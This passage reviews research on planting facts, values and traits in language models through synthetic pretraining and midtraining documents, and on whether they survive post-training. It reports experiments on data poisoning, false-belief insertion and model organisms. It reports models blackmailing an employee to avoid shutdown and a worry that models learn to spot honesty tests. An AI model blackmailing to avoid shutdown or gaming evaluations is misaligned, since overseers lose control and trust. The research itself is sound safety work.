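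The first-quarter result also agrees with the extrapolated lines. For identical copies in the 1B OLMo model at about 500 billion tokens, Chang and colleagues predict that memorisation reaches zero after roughly 40 billion more tokens. The Hubble model trained for longer than that after its last insertion, on 75 billion tokens. The agreement is only rough because the two models differ in batch size and learning rate, but it makes the extrapolation more credible.

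Wei and colleagues see this forgetting as useful, and recommend that developers put sensitive data early in training so that the finished model is less likely to reveal it. A researcher who wants planted facts to survive should instead insert them late. Wei and colleagues also point out that their tests set only a lower limit on what a model has memorised, so the first-quarter model may contain traces that the tests did not detect.

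### The same copies in a longer run

Spreading a fixed number of copies over more text also weakens what the model retains. Wei and colleagues compared their two perturbed 8B models, which saw the same insertions the same number of times but were trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The model trained on 500 billion had memorised less on nearly all tasks, an effect they call dilution. A text with 256 copies appears on average once every 391 million tokens in the shorter run and once every 1.95 billion in the longer one.

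The longer run also roughly indicates how many copies leave a detectable trace. The table extends the earlier comparison of losses on inserted and never-inserted biographies, where a value of 0.5 is chance.

| Copies in 500 billion tokens | Average spacing | 8B model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seen once | 0.538 | 0.506 |
| 4 | 125 billion tokens | 0.652 | 0.557 |
| 16 | 31 billion tokens | 0.897 | 0.696 |
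| 64 | 7.8 billion tokens | 1.0 | 0.928 |
| 256 | 1.95 billion tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Four copies left a detectable trace in the 8B model, although their average spacing was longer than the 105 billion tokens after which the 7B OLMo model was predicted to have lost everything. This may still be consistent with the prediction, because the copies were at random positions and about a third of these biographies had at least one copy in the last tenth of training. Detecting a slightly lower loss is also much easier than getting the model to state the fact.

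Larger models need fewer copies of an inserted fact, so the number that works in a pilot run with a small model should be enough for a larger model trained on the same amount of text. It may not be enough if the larger model also trains for longer.

### Contamination and recency

Benchmark questions that leak into training data are another kind of inserted content, and test accuracy directly measures how much of it the model can still use. Bordt and Pawelczyk scattered questions and answers from seven benchmarks evenly through the 210-billion-token training run of OLMo-2-1B-Exp. Seeing a question 4 times, or once every 52 billion tokens, raised the model's final accuracy on such questions by about one percentage point. Seeing a question 144 times, or once every 1.5 billion tokens, raised accuracy by 19 points.

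Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted another group of questions only early in the run, over about 30 billion tokens, and then trained for roughly 150 billion tokens without them. Most of the effect disappeared. A statistically significant difference remained for questions with 144 copies, which suggests that heavy repetition may have a permanent effect. But a significant difference also remained for questions with only 4 copies, and not for those with 12 or 36. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect that the questions with 4 copies happened to differ from the comparison questions in some other way. The same could be true of those with 144 copies. Comparing each group's score with the twin's score on the same questions would remove this kind of bias.

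Bordt and Pawelczyk's watermarking experiment measures traces that could not be found by asking the model questions. Before processing a passage, a language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Every 1,000 training steps, they added a little random noise to the embeddings of some training passages and recorded it. To test for a watermark, they calculated the direction in which a small change to a passage's original embeddings would change the model's loss the most, and checked whether it lined up with the recorded noise. If the noise had not influenced the model, any alignment would be due to chance.

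At a false alarm rate of 1 percent, the test detected watermarks more often than chance throughout, and it detected later ones more often than earlier ones. The recency effect therefore also appears in a test that doesn't require the model to recall anything. The result also suggests that a passage can leave a faint trace in the weights without noticeably affecting the model's answers. However, noise in embeddings is very different from a fact, so the detection rates are weak evidence of how long a planted belief would last.

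### Planning an insertion that lasts

The earlier a researcher inserts a fact, the more repetition it needs to last until the end of pretraining. A short burst of insertions near the beginning is the least promising design, because even 256 copies in the first quarter of a Hubble run were not enough. A researcher can instead keep inserting copies until the end of the run, and their spacing in the final stretch then probably matters most. Another option is to move all the copies towards the end. This gives a stronger result for the same number of documents, but the fact then goes through little of the later training that made early insertion attractive.

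Even a fact inserted at the very end of pretraining is followed by midtraining and long-context extension, which add 150 billion tokens for the 7B OLMo 3 model. At the latest checkpoint that Chang and colleagues tested, the gain in memorisation is predicted to reach zero after about 390 billion tokens for identical copies and 1.1 trillion for paraphrases. If the same trends applied to OLMo 3, the model would keep roughly 8 percent of the gain from identical copies and 16 percent of the gain from paraphrases, before any loss during post-training.

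This calculation could be wrong in either direction. Chang and colleagues continued training on the same corpus, whereas midtraining uses a different data mix and a new learning-rate schedule. Mathematics and code might interfere less with an invented biography than general web text does, but a higher learning rate would erase the fact faster. It would be safer to measure how much is forgotten in a small trial, or to put some of the documents into midtraining as well.

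In any design, it helps to test the model for the fact right after the insertions stop and again at the end of the run. If the model fails the second test, the first shows whether it forgot the fact or never learned it. More repetition might help in both cases, but a fact that was never learned may need better documents, while a forgotten one needs later or more closely spaced exposures.

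## Can behaviours and values be inserted before post-training, and do they survive it?

Documents added before post-training can change how the finished assistant behaves, even when none of them contains an example conversation. How long the change lasts is less clear. Later training may overwrite a planted fact by accident, but post-training is designed to shape behaviour directly.

### How a description can change behaviour

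If a model trains on many documents about AI systems that find and report security flaws, it learns to expect this of AI systems. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant that describes itself as an AI, and the earlier expectation makes the assistant more likely to report a security flaw it finds. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) call a base model's expectations about how an AI assistant behaves its alignment prior. Documents about AI systems that deceive their developers could instead make the assistant more likely to deceive, which Tice and colleagues call self-fulfilling misalignment.

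According to one theory, the persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and post-training selects and refines the one that becomes the assistant. A simplified version is

$$p(a \mid c) = \sum_k p(k \mid c)\; p(a \mid c, k)$$

where $p(k \mid c)$ is the weight of persona $k$ in context $c$, and $p(a \mid c, k)$ is the probability that this persona takes action $a$. Suppose that in some scenario a model gives a weight of 0.7 to a helpful assistant that blackmails people 2 percent of the time and 0.3 to a science-fiction AI that does so 60 percent of the time. The model then blackmails someone in about 19 percent of cases. Stories that lower the second persona's rate to 20 percent would bring the total down to about 7 percent, without any change to the weights. Post-training could undo some of this by changing the weights.

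Anthropic has some evidence for this account. In a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect that outside the situations its safety training covered, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from fiction. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. They then trained it on generic chat transcripts. The model misbehaved much less often in their tests than one trained without the stories, although the stories were not written to resemble the tests.

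Kutasov and colleagues also converted their documents into questions and answers and trained separate models on those. The models trained on documents did better on tests of factual recall and hallucination. This may be because a base model has learned most of its facts from documents, whereas question-and-answer training may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

A document without dialogue can still give an example of the behaviour, such as a story that shows what an AI chose to do and explains why. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how much these examples matter. They invented a charter for AI systems that assign crews to trading ships, and midtrained models on documents about it. Later demonstrations covered five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the other two clauses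 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a control midtrained on ordinary text. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. When the researchers replaced documents showing these two clauses in action with documents that only described them, the gain shrank in both models.

### Giving later examples a reason

Post-training examples often fit more than one motive. If the crew required by the charter is also the cheapest, an assistant that always picks that crew may be following the charter or minimising cost. Li and colleagues' Model Spec Midtraining uses documents about principles before post-training, which are meant to make the model generalise from the demonstrations in the intended way.

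Baines and colleagues found the same effect with their charter. They midtrained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. After general instruction tuning, they trained both copies on the same 8,192 examples, in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice. In new cases where the two motives conflicted, the first copy followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second maximised profit 92 percent of the time.

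### Inserting values throughout pretraining

Tice and colleagues inserted documents from the start of pretraining. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text and midtrained them on another 50 billion. To test the models, they had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The misaligned action always offers the AI some advantage.

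For each of 2,671 of these questions, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents that show an AI in a similar situation taking the aligned action and give its reasons for rejecting the alternative. A second set shows AIs taking the misaligned action. Either set made up about 1 percent of a model's training data. The other 1,503 questions came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents.

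| Training data | Misaligned answers, questions with matching documents | Misaligned answers, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results are for base models. The model also improved on the textbook questions, which shows that it had not just memorised answers to particular scenarios, although both sets cover similar dilemmas in the same two-choice format. Adding good examples helped more than removing most discussion of AI. Each row describes a single training run, so the 6-point rise from the misaligned documents might be due to chance, but a 36-point fall is unlikely to be.

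In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person comments, written in the voice of the desired character, into about 10 percent of pretraining documents. Half of these documents by volume were harmful and half were harmless. Each comment discusses the preceding text with reference to a 35-article constitution and follows a special token that later marks the assistant's turn in conversations. The model cannot use the comment when predicting the rest of the document, so it learns to predict that text as if nothing had been inserted. The comments average 53 tokens and add about 2.7 billion tokens to a 500-billion-token run.

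The main models have 3 billion parameters and were fine-tuned on the same 300,000 conversations, in which a language model had rewritten the answers to express the desired character. On four-option questions about the constitution, the model trained with comments from the first token scored 66.7 percent, compared with 55.2 percent for the control. On moral dilemmas from another benchmark, it chose the risky action 18.2 percentage points less often than the control. First-person wording seems to have been important, because in smaller trial models, third-person comments gave results close to the control's on the constitution test.

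### Is midtraining early enough?

The two projects reached different conclusions about timing. Tice and colleagues also tested adding documents about aligned AI only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining. Later insertion had a larger effect on base models. After post-training, the model that saw the documents throughout gave misaligned answers 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for the model that saw them only at the end. The late version used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so early insertion gained very little.

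Minder and colleagues gave another model the same comments only during midtraining. This model did no better than the control on the moral dilemmas and only slightly better on the constitution test. It was at least as good as the first-token model at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

Timing may not explain all of this difference. The midtraining version trained only on predicting the comments, with the documents as context, while the first-token version learned to predict both together. When Minder and colleagues stopped a small first-token model from training on the text of harmful documents, leaving only the comments, most of its advantage on the constitution test disappeared. Training on the comments alone may have weakened the midtraining version in the same way.

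The type of test may also matter. The documents in *Alignment Pretraining* describe AIs making the kind of choice being tested, so adding them late may be enough. A model applying general principles to unfamiliar dilemmas may need to see those principles in more contexts. Size matters too, because the first-token advantage over the control on the dilemmas was only 2.2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. Neither project repeated its main runs with different random seeds.

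### What is left after post-training

The clearest example of erosion comes from *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026), in which Cho, Tice and colleagues midtrained the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron Super on a one-to-one mix of constitutional documents and ordinary pretraining text. They trained a control model on the ordinary text alone. Both models then went through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

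The main test is a fictional scenario in which the model handles a company's email. It learns that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model threatens to expose him. Cho and colleagues reported this rate for models before instruction tuning, and Nutter and colleagues later measured it for the released post-trained models.

| Stage | Midtrained on constitutional documents | Control | Gap |
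|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 0% | 19% | 19 points |
| After instruction tuning | 31.5% | 37% | 5.5 points |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% | 12.5 points |

Nutter and colleagues took 400 samples from each model. If the samples are independent, the gaps after instruction tuning and after reinforcement learning each have a 95 percent margin of error of about 6.6 points. The first gap could therefore be due to chance, but the second probably isn't. Neither margin includes variation between training runs.

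During post-training, the midtrained model's blackmail rate rose from 0 to 32.5 percent, and the control's more than doubled. Post-training therefore seems to have made blackmail more likely in general, and only part of the midtrained model's rise is a loss of what the documents taught. The gap between the models is a better measure of survival, and about two thirds of it remained at the end. This is still a weak result for a safety method, since the finished midtrained model blackmails someone in almost a third of cases. On a combined measure of other alignment tests after instruction tuning, the midtrained model scored 94 and the control 93. The midtraining update was still potentially useful, because adding it to the finished control's weights reduced that model's blackmail rate to about 1 percent or less.

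Other models lost less of what had been inserted. Tice and colleagues put all their models through instruction tuning on 2.15 million conversations and then preference training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on aligned documents gave misaligned answers 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. Nutter and colleagues also found that, after instruction tuning, a Qwen model midtrained to care about animal welfare still showed more of that concern than its control.

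However, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also ended up better aligned than the ordinary model after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to misbehaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, researchers who want to use such documents to plant a harmful trait in a test model cannot assume that the trait will survive post-training.

In Minder and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning widened the gap between the first-token model and the control. At the end of pretraining, the first-token model chose the risky action 2.8 points less often than the control. After fine-tuning, it did so 18.2 points less often. Its lead on the constitution test grew from 2.8 points, which could easily be chance, to 11.5. A researcher who tested only the base models would have concluded that the comments had almost no effect.

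They then trained the finished models on 60,000 examples from a chemistry dataset. This made all the models worse on both value tests, though the first-token models still did better than the others. Adding 3,000 safety examples from the earlier fine-tuning largely restored performance. Neither they nor Tice and colleagues tested reinforcement learning.

*How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) covers that case. Korbak and colleagues at OpenAI trained two copies of a pretrained model, about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini, on about 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents. One copy received the aligned set and the other the misaligned set. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

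On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than in the original experiment. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on aligned and misaligned documents usually scored similarly, and at least as well as the model trained on neither. In agentic tests, the three models' average scores were statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made alignment more prominent to the model without teaching it which side to take.

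Anthropic's results are more favourable. Kutasov and colleagues trained an experimental model on a large set of constitutional documents and stories, which reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent after light fine-tuning on chat transcripts. In a separate experiment, they trained three of four versions of a smaller model on constitutional documents, then ran reinforcement learning on all four with tasks that reward harmless behaviour. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, the versions that started out more aligned remained more aligned throughout.

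Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5. It reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test, whereas Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of cases. This does not show how much the documents contributed, because Anthropic improved its chat data and reinforcement learning at the same time. It had also trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test.

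Researchers have also found that behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger can survive post-training when the relevant data was part of pretraining.

### Why the effect lasts in some models and not others

Inserting more text may help, but the amount does not seem to explain the different results. Tice and colleagues used about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens in their main run, 16 times as many as OpenAI. But their late insertion used only about 500 million, not much more than OpenAI, and its effect survived instruction tuning and preference training almost as well as the main run's.

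The kind of post-training probably matters more. Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, so it reinforced the values in the documents. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to technical problems, which did not reinforce the documents' values and may have encouraged other habits. Tice and colleagues included safety examples in their post-training, but these mostly concerned dangerous requests from users rather than deception or power-seeking by the AI. They blame this mismatch for a slight rise in misaligned answers during post-training of the model trained on aligned documents.

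Baines and colleagues tested the effect of conflicting data. They took the GLM model midtrained on the charter and replaced 164 of its 8,192 ambiguous fine-tuning examples, or 2 percent, with examples in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter in 13 percent of new conflict cases, down from 90 percent. For the profit-midtrained model, making 2 percent of the examples pro-charter reduced its preference for profit from 92 to 46 percent. Midtraining on more documents, up to a billion tokens, did not remove this sensitivity.

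This fits the persona account. When examples are ambiguous, the model adopts whichever motive midtraining made more likely, but even a few clear examples favour one motive over the other. This would also explain why production post-training can unintentionally erode inserted values, because large datasets for coding, customer service or problem-solving could easily contain a few percent of examples that reward a different motive.

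The training method had an effect even without conflicting examples. For this comparison, Baines and colleagues added the midtraining update to an instruction-tuned 26-billion-parameter Gemma model. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous cases, the model chose the charter 34 percentage points more often than its control. After reinforcement learning on ambiguous cases without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When they let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted phrases from the charter but still picked the cheapest crew.

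Matching post-training to the inserted character, which Minder and colleagues call persona binding, can strengthen the effect. When they fine-tuned their models on the original answers to the same prompts instead of the rewritten ones, the first-token model lost most of its advantage on the moral dilemmas. In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The first-token model still cited that article about 21 percent as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the control never cited it. The first-token model had evidently learned about these articles in pretraining and carried some of that knowledge into its role as an assistant.

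Quizzing a model organism about an inserted value is a poor substitute for measuring its behaviour. In conversation, Baines and colleagues' charter-trained models showed about the same knowledge and endorsement of the charter whether or not their fine-tuning had included the 2 percent of conflicting examples. An interpretability tool that found the charter in both models would correctly identify what they had learned, but it could easily mislead an investigator about how they would behave. Researchers therefore need to measure the expression rate after every stage of post-training, in both the model and its twin.

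### Could a capable model see through the documents?

Some alignment researchers worry that inserting synthetic documents could backfire. If thousands of generated articles describe events that nothing else in the corpus mentions, a capable model might recognise them as fabricated. It could then infer that its developers had tried to manipulate its beliefs because they did not trust it. The model might imitate the fictional hero who discovers that his world is an illusion and rebels against those who made it. It might then learn to deceive its developers, and later training might not remove this behaviour because the idea came from pretraining.

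The first step has some support, because language models can learn which kinds of document are reliable and give their contents more weight. Defenders of the method cite contrary evidence from Slocum and colleagues, who found that a source's stated reliability made little difference to whether synthetic documents implanted a belief. But those experiments used around 20 million tokens, while Tice and colleagues generated 11 billion, and future models may be better at telling real documents from invented ones.

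Defenders also do not expect a model to understand its own situation well enough during pretraining to react this way. To react later, it would have to recall the documents in detail and reason about them, and by then they would already have given post-training a good starting point. Defenders add that the model would have trained on synthetic text for many other purposes, so it would have little reason to single these documents out. Critics answer that an invented news report about an AI misrepresents the world, unlike a synthetic mathematics problem.

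Another reply is that developers need not deceive the model. They can say openly that the stories are synthetic and explain their purpose, which the critics also support. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that the method can work despite this openness, since their stories were clearly fictional and still reduced misbehaviour. A constitution also avoids part of the problem, because it states what the developers want without claiming that invented events happened. Developers could also give real documents about cooperative AI more weight in training, though there may be too few of them.

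There is no direct evidence that these documents make models resentful, and the critics acknowledge that their argument is speculative. It is also unclear why a model would resent them more than ordinary post-training, which has the same purpose but changes behaviour more openly. OpenAI raises a related concern that would be easier to check. Documents about AI systems facing tests of their honesty might teach a model to recognise such tests and so behave better in evaluations without being more aligned elsewhere.

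## Does a model treat facts inserted early more like real knowledge?

Researchers who insert content early often hope that the model will store it more naturally than content added after post-training. "Naturally" could mean at least four things, and each needs its own test:

1. The model can use the fact in new contexts, including tasks that never mention it.
2. Its unrelated beliefs and preferences stay as they were.
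3. Truth probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, class the fact as true.
4. The parts of the network that process ordinary facts also process the inserted one.

A model can pass some of these tests and fail others. Inserting facts after pretraining already works well on some of them, so it is a fairly strong baseline for early insertion.

### How well post-hoc insertion already works

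Slocum and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of inserting facts after pretraining. They planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in Meta's finished assistant Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. For each fact, they fine-tuned the model on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this with two methods that need less compute: stating the fact in a persuasive system prompt, and AlphaEdit, which directly edits the link between a subject and a fact in the model's weights.

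The facts fall into four groups, from most to least plausible:

| Group | Example of a false fact |
|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Events before that date | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 |
| Subtle technical errors | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
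| Egregious errors | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Three kinds of task tested whether the model could use an inserted fact in new contexts. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450 degrees, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Another was to answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, where hotter ovens would matter. A third was to roughly estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly its ovens wear out. A second language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one.

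The models trained on documents used most of the planted facts in all three kinds of task. The model that had learned cubic gravity even changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. AlphaEdit often taught the model one consequence of a fact without the others. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents, 40,000, from more varied prompts, the models used the facts much more in indirect tasks, though their answers to direct questions hardly changed.

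They also tested whether the models would abandon the beliefs when challenged. They told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and they had another model argue against the fact for four turns. Most beliefs held up, and some models defended them with details from the synthetic documents. Models given only a system prompt abandoned their claims much more often. Longer reasoning made little difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens in a test with Qwen3-32B.

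Insertion was more brittle for egregiously false facts. Like Wang and colleagues' Claude 3.5 Haiku, the cubic-gravity model applied the planted law in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Insertion generally worked better when the original model gave the false answer a higher probability (r² was near 0.6 on most measures). The good results for recent events are less impressive than they look, because the original model often already favoured the false version.

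Nobody seems to have run this full set of tests on facts inserted before post-training. The closest evidence is mixed. Hubble's 8B model could fill in an invented person's details after training on 16 copies of a biography, but did much worse when given only the name. The small amount of training text may explain that gap, since 16 copies of a short text are very little compared with 40,000 varied documents about one claim. A fair comparison would use the same facts and documents at both points in training.

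### What truth probes find

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of numbers $h$. A truth probe learns weights $w$ and a constant $b$ from statements known to be true or false, and then estimates

$$P(\text{true} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

for a new statement. Slocum and colleagues trained such probes on 200 general-knowledge questions with true and false answers. They then applied them to pairs of statements, one giving the planted answer and the other the real one. An insertion counted as successful only if the probe classed the planted answer as true and the real answer as false.

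By this measure, inserting documents worked for most facts outside the egregious group. System prompts also worked, even though the models often gave up the prompted claims when challenged. Passing an ordinary truth probe is therefore weak evidence that a model holds a belief firmly.

In a second, stricter test, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts they had not planted. For each of the 60 topics in turn, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. The probe could now learn from planted falsehoods, and it classed most of those it was tested on as false. It missed all the false facts about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

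A model may represent planted facts differently without disbelieving them. Slocum and colleagues found that one of these probes was responding to features for hypothetical situations and for how normal a text seems. Their synthetic documents also contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore have been responding to the documents' style. If so, putting the same documents into pretraining might produce the same difference, and writing them better could help more than inserting them earlier.

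Nutter and colleagues ran truth probes on models with post-hoc insertions but reported no probe results for the model they midtrained. It is still unknown whether early insertion does better on this test.

### Lost preferences and leaking documents

Training can plant a fact firmly in a model and still damage the model in other ways. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) tested three existing collections of model organisms: the AuditBench models, models trained to play strong characters such as a poet, and models made broadly misaligned by training on narrowly harmful data. Most still did well on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but none performed close to its original model on the full set of tests, and almost all had less coherent preferences.

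The measure of coherence is called μ-decisiveness. Researchers repeatedly ask the model which of two things it prefers, then fit a model of its preferences that gives a probability $P(x \succ y)$ of choosing $x$ over $y$. Decisiveness is the average of

$$|2P(x \succ y) - 1|$$

over pairs of items. A pair contributes 0 if the model chooses at random, 0.8 if it picks the same item 90 percent of the time, and 1 if it always picks the same one. A planted trait can legitimately change what a model prefers, but that alone need not make its choices less consistent. Nutter and colleagues, who used 500 items, found that post-hoc insertion lowered the decisiveness of Qwen3-14B from 65 to 33 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over four AuditBench behaviours.

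Arcadia Alignment also found that planted content leaked into unrelated answers. The AuditBench documents describe an invented AI system called PRISM-4, made by an invented company, Nexus Research. When asked what had inspired an author to write a book, one model answered that it was PRISM-4's communication patterns. Qwen models trained on these documents mentioned PRISM-4 or Nexus in 15.2 percent of 18,584 responses. In a sample of 300 of those responses, 41 percent were answers to prompts unrelated to AI or to the model itself. Models do not normally bring up ordinary facts in unrelated answers, however well they know them.

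Some of the other evidence of damage is weaker. One AuditBench model stopped using its reasoning format correctly in almost half of cases, but one of AuditBench's developers replied in the comments that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning. Their main results also came from Llama models, not Qwen. Another commenter thought the loss of decisiveness might be real but most of the other evidence was weak. For example, a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well.

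That commenter also argued that how much the damage matters depends on what the models are for. An unusual model may be suitable for studying an extreme character or emergent misalignment, but less suitable as a hard test for auditors. Damage also matters when researchers study how a model stores facts, because a difference between planted and ordinary facts could be a side effect of the damage.

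### Reality drift

Testing for reality drift is a more direct way to measure damage to unrelated beliefs. Reality drift is a model's loss of the ability to tell real entities from invented ones that the inserted documents never mention. Nutter and colleagues tested for it with 50 real entities, such as Marie Curie and penicillin; 49 from well-known fiction, such as Harry Potter; and 47 that they made up and could not find on the web, such as Orrenhaus Labs.

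They asked questions such as "Is Orrenhaus Labs real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings. Averaging over seven wordings and several system prompts gives a belief score $b_\theta(e)$ for each entity $e$. The separation between real entities and a group $g$ of unreal ones, and the resulting drift, are

$$\text{Sep}_g(\theta) = \underset{e\,\in\,\text{real}}{\text{mean}}\; b_\theta(e) - \underset{e\,\in\,g}{\text{mean}}\; b_\theta(e), \qquad \text{Drift}_g = \text{Sep}_g(\theta_0) - \text{Sep}_g(\theta)$$

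where $\theta_0$ is the model before the insertion. For the official Qwen3-14B assistant, the separation between real and made-up entities was 87 points. After post-hoc insertion of the AuditBench documents it averaged 31, a drift of 56 points. The models now gave Harry Potter a 55 percent chance of being real, up from 1 percent.

These scores could be misleading, because for four of the seven wordings, the two endings together typically received less than 5 percent of the probability. So Nutter and colleagues also let the models answer freely and had another model judge the replies. By this measure, belief in made-up entities after post-hoc insertion was 58 percent, close to the original 60. Belief in characters and companies from well-known fiction was 30 percent instead of 53, so the original measure exaggerates that part of the drift.

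### The same documents before and after instruction tuning

Nutter and colleagues also ran the closest direct comparison of early and late insertion. They used AuditBench's documents about an AI system that cares strongly about animal welfare, and trained three versions of Qwen3-14B:

- The midtrained model started from the base model. It trained on 39,989 synthetic documents (13.6 million tokens) mixed with the same amount of educational web text, and then went through instruction tuning on 200,000 examples.
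- The control went through the same two stages, but ordinary web text of the same length replaced each synthetic document.
- The post-hoc model started from the finished control and then trained on the synthetic documents.

They could not use the official Qwen assistant for this because they had no way to repeat its post-training on a midtrained model. A fourth version, which imitated midtraining by grafting, is less relevant here. The table gives averages over two training seeds.

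| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the planted entities are real | 53% | 94–95% | 94–95% |
| Belief that unrelated made-up entities are real | Baseline | 5 points above control | 61% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82% | 92% | 3% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 75% | 74% | 54% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 20% | 25% | 35% |
| Harmless requests refused | 5% | 7% | 47% |
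| Preference coherence (μ-decisiveness) | 18 | 16 | 11 |
| Expression of the animal-welfare trait | 29 | 46 | 66 |

After either insertion, the model treated PRISM-4 and Nexus Research as real. The midtrained model did so with almost no reality drift, while the post-hoc model also treated most of the made-up entities as real. The control's belief in made-up entities was probably around 30 percent, judging by how much of the drift the grafted version avoided. This is the best evidence that early insertion can leave unrelated beliefs intact where late insertion does not.

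However, the midtrained model showed the trait less strongly. Nutter and colleagues asked 200 questions designed to bring out the trait and scored the answers from 0 to 100. Midtraining raised the score by 17 points over the control, while post-hoc insertion raised it by 37. The midtrained model may have learned the trait less well, or instruction tuning may have weakened it. In either case, the experiment does not support the idea that early insertion makes planted content more usable.

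The midtrained model scored 10 points higher than the control in mathematics. Documents about animal welfare are unlikely to teach arithmetic, which suggests that the score can vary a good deal for other reasons. The post-hoc model's collapse in mathematics is far too large for such variation to explain, and it appeared with both seeds. But the post-hoc model did better than the control on graduate-level science. The control scored below the 25 percent that guessing would give on that four-option test, which suggests that these scores partly depend on whether the model answers in the expected format. The post-hoc model may have lost the ability to work through and present a solution without losing all of its knowledge.

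### Is the difference caused by timing?

Midtraining and post-hoc insertion differed in their training data as well as their order. The midtrained model saw a half-and-half mix of synthetic documents and ordinary web text, whereas the post-hoc model trained on synthetic documents alone. In a separate experiment with false facts, Nutter and colleagues mixed 10,000 synthetic documents with 5,000 ordinary ones and 5,000 conversations. With this mixture, post-hoc insertion caused an average drift of 20 points on made-up entities, compared with 56 for the AuditBench documents. The documents and other settings also differed, so the mixture may not be the only reason for the smaller drift, but a post-hoc model trained on the same half-and-half mix as the midtrained model would have been a better comparison.

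The post-hoc training was also aggressive compared with the instruction tuning before it. Instruction tuning took only 246 steps, with a peak learning rate of 0.000005. Post-hoc insertion took about 5,000 steps, though with smaller batches, at a constant learning rate of twice that peak. This could plausibly have overwritten much of what the model had learned about answering questions.

Nutter and colleagues tried lower learning rates for the post-hoc model:

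| Learning rate | Expression of the trait | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 | 57 | 87% |
| 0.000005 | 54 | 60% |
| 0.000007 | 56 | 13% |
| 0.00001 (main setting, two seeds) | 69 and 63 | 4% and 2% |

At the lowest rate, the post-hoc model kept its mathematical ability and still expressed the trait more strongly than the midtrained model, which scored 46. This is a single run, but it shows that post-hoc insertion can preserve mathematical ability, so the collapse in the main comparison is poor evidence for inserting early.

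The result on reality drift is harder to attribute to the learning rate. This table does not include drift, but Nutter and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate on it when training another trait into the official Qwen assistant. Cutting the rate to a quarter of its usual value lowered belief in made-up entities only from 55 to 47 percent, still far above the original 5.5 percent. A post-hoc run with a lower learning rate would probably still have caused considerable drift.

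Tagging the synthetic documents had a larger effect. Some researchers, including Slocum and colleagues, put a short tag at the start of each document and exclude it from the loss, so the model can associate the documents with the tag but does not learn to write it. When Nutter and colleagues added tags to the AuditBench documents, average belief in made-up entities after post-hoc insertion fell from 59 to 28 percent. Expression of the traits also fell, by 13 points. Stronger expression often comes with more damage, so some of the midtrained model's advantage may reflect its weaker trait. Nutter and colleagues recommend comparing methods at equal levels of expression, which this experiment did not do.

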